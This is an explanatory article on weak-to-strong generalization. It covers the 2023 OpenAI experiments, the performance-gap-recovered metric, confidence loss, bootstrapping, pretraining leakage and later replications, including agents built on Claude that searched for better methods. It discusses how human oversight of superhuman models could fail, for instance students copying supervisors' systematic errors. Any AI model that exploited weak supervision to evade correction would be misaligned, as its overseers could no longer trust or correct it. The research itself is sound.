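# Weak-to-strong generalization and indirect feedback during pretraining

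## What weak supervision and indirect feedback are

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable AI model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI reported it for language models in 2023. In their experiments, the strong model received the labels after pretraining, when it had already learned most of what it knew from text. The experiments don't show whether a weak signal can also steer a stronger model during pretraining.

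Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that ordinary pretraining on text is what makes later weak supervision work. The second is that a weak signal added during pretraining can make a model more capable. The third is that such a signal can shape how the model behaves, such as whether it is honest. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, filtering the training text could raise a model's exam scores without changing its honesty.

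### Supervising work that nobody can fully check

Developers steer today's models largely with human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagined an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses nearly the same example and notes that models already generate vast amounts of code.

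Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Testing whether humans had successfully supervised a model on questions too hard for them would require the correct answers, which humans may not have. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman system, and the experimenters could score both. The analogy is imperfect because a small model's mistakes may not resemble those of a tired or outwitted human, but anyone with two models of different sizes can run this kind of experiment.

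### How a language model gets made

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did. The text supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Predicting well takes a good deal of knowledge. For example, a model that can add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't.

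Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model does this over a huge and varied body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions.

Midtraining comes next, if the developer uses it. The objective stays much the same, but the text is chosen more selectively. *OctoThinker* (2025) says the term reportedly came from an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024, and notes that it has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it loosely as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents among the abilities that developers use it to strengthen. Developers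 usually also lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the rate falling from its pretraining plateau to nearly zero, and suggests that this helps to consolidate what the model has learned.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples of the desired behaviour. It usually also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

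The score often comes from a reward model. To build one, developers collect conversations with two or more candidate replies and ask people which reply they prefer. They then train a model to predict those preferences. Once it predicts them well enough, it can score far more replies than people could read. Errors in the human comparisons pass into the reward model, and then into any assistant the developers train with it. This is one reason researchers care whether a strong reward model can be better than the judgments it was trained on.

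### Supervisor, student, ceiling

The standard experiment needs a task with known correct answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Burns and colleagues split each of their language datasets in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the correct labels, then had it label the second half. Its labels are probabilities ("80% likely to be positive"), and many of them favor the wrong answer.

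A larger pretrained model, the strong student, then learns from the second half of the data with only the weak supervisor's labels. For comparison, the experimenters fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with good supervision.

Those three scores give the usual measure of success, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

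PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points and the student has closed 15 of them, so PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that equals its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative PGR (a score of 55% here would give −0.25), and one that beats the ceiling model gets more than 1.

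PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, because that gap is the denominator. If the supervisor scores 79% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 79.5% gets a PGR of 0.5, and a student at 78.5% gets −0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, those two students differ by ten answers. Chance alone typically moves a score near 80% by slightly more than one point (one standard error), which here shifts PGR by slightly more than 1. In the earlier example, where the gap is 20 points, a one-point error in the student's score shifts PGR by only 0.05.

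Experimenters handle this in different ways. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on openly available models, dropped four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored close to perfect on them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their two models partly because there was a substantial gap between them. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the gap is negative, meaning that the weak model outscores the ceiling. This happened on two of four benchmarks when one model supervised another of nearly the same size.

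PGR also doesn't measure the absolute gain in accuracy. Recovering three quarters of the gap means a gain of 15 points when the gap is 20 points but only 0.75 points when it is one point, so it makes sense to read the raw scores first.

### Why a student might surpass its supervisor, and why it might not

It seems odd that the student outperforms its supervisor, because training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

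Burns and colleagues explained this as elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has. A base model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether a piece of code does what the user asked for, but it hasn't been trained to report this when asked. The weak labels only need to indicate which of the many things it could report is wanted, rather than teach it about code, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far pretraining has to go before there is anything to elicit.

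In teaching, by contrast, the supervisor passes on something the student did not have. The distinction is less clear in practice than in theory. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to separate the two sources of improvement, because a weak supervisor may have knowledge that the strong student lacks. The trained students generalized more like a strong model whose own knowledge had been drawn out than like the weak supervisor, but some knowledge had also clearly passed from the supervisor to the students. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes a mathematical case where teaching is essential. The student has a hard, general skill from pretraining, the supervisor contributes an easier, specialized one, and the student ends up with both. Too much training on the supervisor's data can make the student lose the hard skill.

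Weak-to-strong generalization can fail if the student imitates its supervisor's errors. Given unlimited labels and the ability to fit them exactly, the student would become a copy of its supervisor, and PGR would be 0. EleutherAI concludes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at fitting the supervisor's labels, even though that is the task it is trained on. In its account, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude rules than for the truth, and the student ends up closer to the truth only because pretraining already inclined it that way.

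The kind of error a weak supervisor makes matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose two supervisors each mislabel a fifth of a set of film reviews. One makes mistakes at random. The student can't predict which labels will be wrong, so its best policy over many reviews is to learn what positive reviews look like. The other labels plain reviews correctly but calls every sarcastic one positive, a rule that a student good at spotting sarcasm can easily learn. Burns and colleagues found that equally accurate weak labels could produce very different students, depending on which labels were wrong.

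They also gave a reason to expect the copying problem to get worse. Their strong students had no particular training in imitating small models, but a future system pretrained on human writing will have had extensive training in predicting what humans say. If that system is then trained on human labels, the easiest thing for it to learn might be to predict what the human would have said.

### Indirect feedback during pretraining

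In one sense, every language model has already had indirect feedback during pretraining. The text that Burns and colleagues' models learned from was full of human answers, corrections and arguments, including questions much like those in the tests. The strong models had therefore seen good performance before they were trained with weak supervision. Burns and colleagues called this pretraining leakage and worried that it may have made the models' abilities unusually easy to elicit.

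Deliberate indirect feedback is any signal that someone adds to a model's training text, targets or rewards during pretraining, in place of correct labels for the behaviour they ultimately want.

One form of weak supervision comes from a smaller model, through its predictions or its choice of text. In distillation, the large model learns to match the small model's probabilities for the next token, alongside or instead of learning to predict the token that actually came next. Developers can also use a small model to select the large model's training data, for example based on the small model's perplexity on each document (a measure of how badly it predicts the text, where lower is better). The large model then trains on the selected documents without using the small model's predictions directly.

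Indirect feedback can also come from a classifier or a judge model that scores text. A classifier sorts text into categories such as toxic and harmless, and a judge model is a language model that rates or compares passages. Developers can use the scores to remove text, to add labels that the model reads along with the text, or to compute rewards. Such a score is a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in for the quality people care about. A toxicity score, for example, may rise at any mention of violence, even in a sober history of a war.

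The remaining channel is the content of documents that people select or write to shape a model's behaviour. Someone who wants a model to admit its mistakes might add many stories and essays in which AI systems do so. These documents come with no scores and no second set of predictions. The model predicts their next tokens as it does for any other document, and the people who added them hope it will come to behave like the AI systems described.

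These channels can mix, for example when a judge model selects documents that a smaller model wrote. It still helps to identify which channel carries the signal, because the risk that the student copies the weaker model differs between them. Distillation trains the student directly to predict a weaker model, which the students in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments had not practiced. With a filter, the student sees only the documents that the weaker model selected.

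How a weak signal can help also depends on when in training it is applied. A student fine-tuned on weak labels already has knowledge from pretraining, so any gain may come from eliciting that knowledge. A model at the start of pretraining has almost no knowledge to elicit, so a weak signal that helps then must affect what the model learns from the text or how quickly it learns it.

### When such feedback counts as weak-to-strong supervision

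Plenty of useful tricks with training data involve a small model somewhere, and it would be a stretch to call all of them weak-to-strong supervision. Three tests help to sort them:

1. Is the supervisor weaker than the finished student in the respect that matters?
2. Does the student end up better than the supervisor?
3. How much of a known ceiling does the student reach?

A smaller model is not necessarily a weaker supervisor. A compact classifier trained on thousands of careful human judgments about toxicity may recognize toxic text better than a base model a hundred times larger, so its feedback is expert supervision. When a large, finished assistant writes documents to shape a smaller model, the supervisor is stronger than the student. The supervisor also has to be compared with the student as it will be at the end of training. Early in pretraining, a fully trained small model will beat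 a large one that has barely started at nearly everything, but this is little evidence about whether the small model could supervise the large one later.

Under Yao and colleagues' strict definition, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student's expected error, measured against the truth, is lower than the supervisor's. This is a reasonable test in fine-tuning experiments. In pretraining it can be far too easy to pass, because the student is also learning from ordinary text, and a large model would normally outgrow a small one without help. For example, a supervisor might score 60%, while a large model scores 70% after plain pretraining and 68% when the supervisor's signal is added. The student still beats its supervisor by eight points, but the signal has made it two points less accurate. A pretraining study therefore needs a control in which the same model gets the same amount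 of training without the signal. The problem can also arise in fine-tuning. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports strong students that were more accurate than their supervisors before the weak-to-strong training and lost accuracy through it.

When the supervision consists of documents about behaviour, it is sometimes unclear what "better than the supervisor" means, because a collection of stories, for example, has no honesty score. To make the comparison, experimenters would have to give the stories' author, whether a person or a model, the same honesty test they give the student.

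The ceiling is the hardest part to carry over to pretraining. In fine-tuning, measuring it takes one more short training run, on correct labels. In pretraining, it could take a second pretraining run with a correct version of the signal, which would use many times more compute, and for a quality like good character nobody has a correct version. Without a ceiling, PGR can't be calculated. A study can still show that a weak signal improved a model over its control, and by how many points, but not how much better the model would have become under good supervision.

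## The 2023 experiments with small supervisors and large students

Burns and colleagues had a long series of base models that differ mainly in scale, which most researchers lack. All of them share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and GPT-4 is the largest. Pretraining it took roughly ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the headline results is a small model from this series, not the model that OpenAI released as GPT-2.

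Every model in the series learned from the same pretraining text, so a large model's advantage over a small one doesn't come from better data. Using the same text throughout also limits what the comparisons can show about indirect feedback.

### Language questions, chess puzzles and chatbot preferences

Burns and colleagues took the language tasks from 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, and turned them all into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question, for example, became several items, each asking whether one candidate answer to the question was correct. They kept the numbers of yes and no answers about equal, so random guessing scores 50%.

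The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. The model reads the game so far as a list of moves and has to produce the best next move. Each puzzle has many possible answers instead of two, and the weak label is the supervisor's top choice, without a probability.

The third task used OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models. The model scores two candidate replies to a conversation, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that the person preferred the second. This is the closest of the three tasks to how developers align assistants. The experimenters measured only how often a reward model agreed with the human preferences, and did not train an assistant with it.

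The researchers trained a weak supervisor, a student and a ceiling model for each task and pair of model sizes. For the yes-or-no questions, they replaced each model's last layer, which normally gives a probability for every token, with one that has two outputs. Training was short, with two passes through the language data, one through the reward-modelling data and five through a set of 50,000 chess puzzles.

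While developing their methods, Burns and colleagues checked results against the correct answers many times, which nobody supervising a superhuman model could do. Repeated checking can make a method look better than it is, because experimenters keep whatever happens to score well. To limit this, Burns and colleagues left GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

### Results of training on the weak labels alone

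The simplest approach, which Burns and colleagues call naive fine-tuning, is to train the student on the weak labels and do nothing else. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but by very different margins.

On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had used many orders of magnitude more computation. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is encouraging because the worry is that students will get further and further ahead of their supervisors. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was only about 25%.

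The trend was the opposite in chess. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew, and it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Training on weak labels made some students of very weak supervisors worse, so that they chose the right move less often than a model of the same size with no chess fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this decline, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the student before fine-tuning.

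In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues plot the accuracies on a scale from 60% to 72%, so a tenth of the gap is at most about 1.2 percentage points.

The method did worst on the task that most resembles real alignment work. In 2023, Burns and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, without additional work, "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". They changed "will likely" to "may" in the conference version published the next year.

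### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

A student that simply fits the weak labels has no reason to overrule them. The remedy that worked best on the language tasks was an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The extra term rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, including when the supervisor disagrees. Burns and colleagues define this confidence loss as

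L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's yes-or-no answer, which is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student's probability matches a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

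This is the same as training the student towards a single blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor outputs 0.8, the student outputs 0.3, t is 0.5 and α is 0.75. The student's answer rounds down to 0, so the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. The confidence loss therefore pushes the student slightly down, away from its supervisor, whereas ordinary training would have pulled it up towards 0.8.

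The weight α on the student's own predictions starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gives the student some time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions start to override them. But the formula doesn't check those predictions against the true answers, so it reinforces a confident mistake just as it does a confident correct answer.

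The threshold also relies on outside information. The experimenters set t so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch count as yes, which makes sense only because they knew the datasets were balanced. They report that this usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. They also say it is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out open-ended writing.

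With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement of the work that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That is far better than the supervisor but still a model generation below GPT-4's full ability.

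The benefit of the confidence loss depended on a large size gap between supervisor and student. For smaller students it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning, and it sometimes hurt when the two models were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The announcement says that it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". EleutherAI later worked with much smaller models and found only weak evidence that it helps at that scale.

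### Smaller steps and earlier stopping

In chess, the gap between supervisor and student was too large, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which splits the gap into smaller steps. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger one, and so on. The experiment used two intermediate model sizes between the first supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

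Bootstrapping worked in chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had flattened out under naive fine-tuning. Preliminary experiments showed small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. This makes sense because PGR under naive fine-tuning didn't fall in those two settings as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from splitting the gap into smaller steps. Bootstrapping is an old idea for aligning superhuman systems (align a slightly superhuman model, then have it help align the next), and these results give it modest support.

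Stopping training early also helped when the correct answers were used to choose the stopping point. In reward modelling, stopping when the student's accuracy against those answers peaked raised PGR by about 5 points. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. The researchers call this use of the correct answers "cheating". The results show how much good labels for a small test set might help, but the method can't be used where correct answers don't exist.

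Several more conventional methods helped little or not at all. Burns and colleagues tried training the student only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when around 60% of the labels were correct, and the benefit was gone at 70% to 80%. They saw no significant gain from some standard ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model, or from adding random noise to the labels. They hadn't tuned these methods carefully, so better tuning might improve the results.

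### How much of the supervisor's error the students copied

The early-stopping results suggest that students get worse when they learn too much from their supervisors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's true accuracy rise at first and then fall well before the end of its first pass through the data. The students were learning the supervisor's habits, which carried over to new questions. This differs from the usual form of overfitting, in which a model memorizes training examples after seeing them repeatedly, because these students had not yet seen any example twice.

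Agreement between student and supervisor shows a similar pattern. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student that agrees with it only when it is right can agree on at most 70%, so any higher agreement must include shared mistakes. With naive fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three tasks and at all sizes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly by reducing the copied mistakes. Where it worked best, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

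Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning.

If so, the results should depend on how easy the mistakes are to copy, and an experiment with artificial supervisors supports this. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of science questions, each a long list of numbers. The weak supervisor could use only the first part of each list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. They then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct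 labels at random. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random flips can't be predicted.

The most informative version combined the two by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Later mathematical work has made this precise. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarizes that work as showing that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

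A weak supervisor may systematically fail on hard questions. To study this separately from the effect of wrong labels, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models got better at puzzles on average, including some much harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, however, training on correct answers to easy ones didn't help, and the models did about the same as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

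Another experiment looked inside the students. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. If a probe can find the right answer, the model represents it in an accessible form. These are the average accuracies on a subset of the language tasks:

| What the experimenters trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, using correct labels | 72% |
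| Whole model on weak labels, then a probe using correct labels | 78% |
| Whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Both probes were trained on correct labels, so the six-point difference between them comes from the fine-tuning on weak labels. Even though many of the weak labels were wrong, fine-tuning on them made the truth easier to read from the model's activations. The 78% is also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the students' own answers, so the students represented more about the right answer than their answers showed. This is good evidence for elicitation, but it doesn't provide a ready-made way to get the better answers out, because the probe needs correct labels that a real supervisor would lack. The researchers suggest using weak labels to make a concept easier to detect, then looking for another way to read it.

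### More next-token prediction before the weak labels

Of these remedies, only early stopping, which was impractical, did much for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suspected that base models have no ready concept of one reply being better than another. If so, better use of the weak labels won't solve the problem, because the models have little for the labels to elicit.

They tried to fix this with a step they call generative fine-tuning, which resembles a little more pretraining. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the next token on the ChatGPT conversations, including both the good and the bad replies. They left out the human ratings, so nothing in this text marked one reply as better than another. The step had a precedent in older work, where a language model trained on online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment without labels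 showing which reviews were positive.

After generative fine-tuning, students learned more from the weak labels. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points, a large gain where it had started at about 10%. The extra step also improved models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues measured the new students against a higher ceiling, set by a model that had gone through the same step. Combined with the "cheating" form of early stopping, generative fine-tuning brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, about as good as the results on chess and language.

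The experimenters also gave the extra training to the supervisors, to test whether the student had gained only because it had seen conversations that its supervisor had not. PGR still improved. In that version, every model had in effect gone through a slightly longer pretraining that ended with chatbot conversations.

This experiment is the closest the study comes to testing feedback during pretraining. It trained the model on unlabeled text with the pretraining objective before any weak supervision, which today would count as a very small midtraining stage. The result supports the idea that the text a model is trained on beforehand affects how well weak labels work afterwards. This is the study's only language-model experiment that changes that text.

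The result of the extra step doesn't show that a weak signal can be effective during pretraining, because the weak supervisor had no part in that step. It didn't write, choose or score the conversations, and the student was trained on its judgments only later, as labels. Some of the replies also came from humans or stronger models, so the students may have learned what a good reply looks like from writers who were better at the task than their supervisor. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work repeat the experiment with replies from weaker models only. That version would be much more relevant to weak feedback in pretraining.

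The experiment compares students with the extra step to students without it, so it doesn't separate the effect of relevant text from the effect of more training. A third group, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would separate the two. The precedent with reviews suggests that relevance matters, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues name two main ways their experiments differ from the future problem of supervising superhuman models, and both could make weak-to-strong generalization look easier than it will be. One is imitation saliency, which is how easily the student can represent what its supervisor would say. The student models in 2023 had no practice copying small models, while a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting human mistakes.

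To see how much imitation could hurt, the researchers made it trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could then fit the labels perfectly by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding the confidence loss raised the average only to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although a few datasets did better.

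This test is extreme, since in real training the supervisor's answer won't be printed in every question. It still shows that a strong student's knowledge doesn't stop it from copying its supervisor when copying is easy enough, because the kinds of model, the tasks and the students' knowledge of those tasks were the same as before.

### Pretraining leakage

The other difference is pretraining leakage, meaning that the students had already read human answers to similar questions. For example, Burns and colleagues think the pretraining text very likely included simple science questions similar to those in one of their datasets. A superhuman model's pretraining text may contain no examples of its most important abilities, because no human could have written them. The model might instead acquire those abilities through reinforcement learning, and they could be harder to elicit.

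Leakage matters even more for the question of feedback during pretraining, because human text is a form of supervision. In effect, each student had two supervisors: a small model with a modest set of flawed labels, and a very large number of human writers, many of them better at the task than the small model. Of the two, PGR compares the student only with the small model, so it doesn't measure how much the student learned from the writers.

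The experiments show that weak labels can draw out knowledge that a student obtained with a great deal of human help. They do not establish that indirect feedback during pretraining already works, because the human writing used in pretraining was often strong supervision, not weak, and the researchers never compared students trained on it with students that were not.

The chess data is a small example of using a proxy signal to choose pretraining text. OpenAI included only games whose players were rated at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player, and a rating is a proxy for good moves. But the games record the moves those players made, which weren't always the best, while the puzzles ask for the best move. Burns and colleagues had no models trained on unfiltered games for comparison, so the effect of the filter is unknown. It clearly didn't make chess knowledge easy for a weak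 supervisor to elicit, given how poorly the large students did.

Prompting results also suggest that the large models already had much of the ability they needed before fine-tuning. On seven of the language datasets, the researchers put five example questions with answers in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. With correct answers, the largest models came close to models fine-tuned on correct labels. With the weak supervisor's answers, the largest students did as well as or better than those naively fine-tuned on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better still. Since five examples of doubtful quality did about as much for these models as a whole dataset of them, the labels can't have taught them much. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has already seen,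 but they didn't test this.

### An image experiment without human labels in pretraining

To partly address the leakage problem, Burns and colleagues tested image models. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their students were models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. A DINO model was never trained on a picture labeled "dog", so any knowledge it has of dogs is latent, as a superhuman model's knowledge might be.

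AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories. The experimenters then trained a linear probe on each DINO model's activations using those labels, and tested it on 10,000 other images. They used two DINO models with different network designs:

| DINO model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
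| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a student whose pretraining included examples of the task done well. The stronger student gained more points but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling, finishing more than ten points below that ceiling.

This experiment differs from the language experiments because the DINO models stayed fixed and only the probe on top of them learned from AlexNet's labels. The students therefore could not change their internal representations to fit their supervisor's mistakes, as a language model can under full fine-tuning. People also recognize the categories easily, so the test provides little evidence about knowledge that no human has. The experiment addresses leakage by removing the labels from pretraining, so it doesn't show what effect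 a weak signal would have there.

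## Later fine-tuning experiments with weak labels

In most later experiments with the 2023 design, students have continued to outperform their weak supervisors, even when the two models came from different developers. Methods for increasing this advantage have been less reliable, and many help on one dataset but not on another. Several of the best recent results rely on correct labels from a related task or on a program that checks answers.

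### Repeating the experiment with open models

The language models that Burns and colleagues used all shared pretraining data and a general architecture, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for unrelated models. EleutherAI tested this by using Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has 0.5 billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where it had room to.

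EleutherAI then tried to increase the gains, mostly without success. The confidence loss from 2023 did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvements were uneven enough that chance could explain them (p = 0.135 or 0.079, depending on the test). Two other changes to the loss were no more convincing. One rewarded confidence slightly differently, and the other trained the student only on questions it was unsure about.

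The researchers fitted linear probes and similar classifiers to Llama's internal activations using the weak labels. They used the classifiers' predictions as final answers, as replacement labels, or as a filter that dropped the most disputed tenth of the labels. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although a probe occasionally beat the student on a particular dataset. Burns and colleagues had got better results from probes, but they trained theirs on correct labels.

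Researchers can use a student that is more accurate than its supervisor to relabel the training data, then train a fresh copy on the new labels. EleutherAI did this twice in a row and saw no consistent improvement. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested it in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, using models from 0.5B to 7B and eight datasets covering skills such as school mathematics, planning and fact-checking. Students trained on weak labels beat their supervisors on average, but a second student trained on the first one's labels got fewer answers right. Mixing the two sets of labels also did worse than using the weak labels alone. Zhou and colleagues think that a student's own labels mostly reinforce its existing predictions, which makes it overconfident, while a weaker model's labels are more varied.

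Degrading the labels for one skill at a time barely changed the student's other skills. This is mildly reassuring, since a supervisor who is bad at one skill may not harm what the student learns about the others.

### Choosing which labels to use

Another approach is to leave the training method alone and discard labels that are probably wrong. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, the student trains on its own answer. If not, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. These are the PGRs when GPT-2 supervised a 14B Qwen model on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning about a story (CosmosQA):

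| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels alone | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Weak labels with the confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective labels | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its GPT-2 supervisor. With a better supervisor, a 1.8B Qwen model, the same loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 0.18 to 0.33. In 2023 the confidence loss had helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was large, but the GPT-2 result shows that a large gap is not enough. The selective method did best on all three datasets with both supervisors, but its classifier had to learn from correct labels on a different dataset.

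Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer was right from its activations at the end of the answer. They trained the network on a benchmark with known answers, then used it to pick the most trustworthy weak labels on other benchmarks. A 14B student trained on labels picked this way from a 0.6B supervisor scored 87.1% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 87.0% for a model trained on the same number of correct labels. The network was less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

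Before any fine-tuning, the 14B model already scored 79.4%, while its supervisor scored 52.6%. With a ceiling of 87.0%, that is already a PGR of 0.78. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 86.0%, and filtering the labels added another 1.1 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the student's score before fine-tuning instead of the supervisor's score, which gives 87% for random labels and 101% for filtered ones. When the student starts this far ahead of its supervisor, a high PGR mostly reflects how good the pretrained model already was.

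### Claude agents searching for a method

In 2026, Wen and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the 2023 methods had done worst on this kind of task. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000 in computing costs, their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

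One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as a noisy report of a hidden correct label and estimates what the correct label probably is:

1. Before any training, the strong model says which reply is better, under several wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders. Its average preference gives a starting probability, p, that reply A is better. If its preference changes with the wording, it is less reliable.
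2. The method estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example. It needs two rates: how often the supervisor picks A when A is better (call this r), and how often it picks A when B is better (call this s). Both can depend on how confident the two models are and whether they agree. No correct labels are available, so the method chooses the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
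3. Bayes' rule combines the two sources. If the supervisor picked A, the new probability that A is better is p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·s).
4. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the original labels. Its improved predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and the cycle runs twice.

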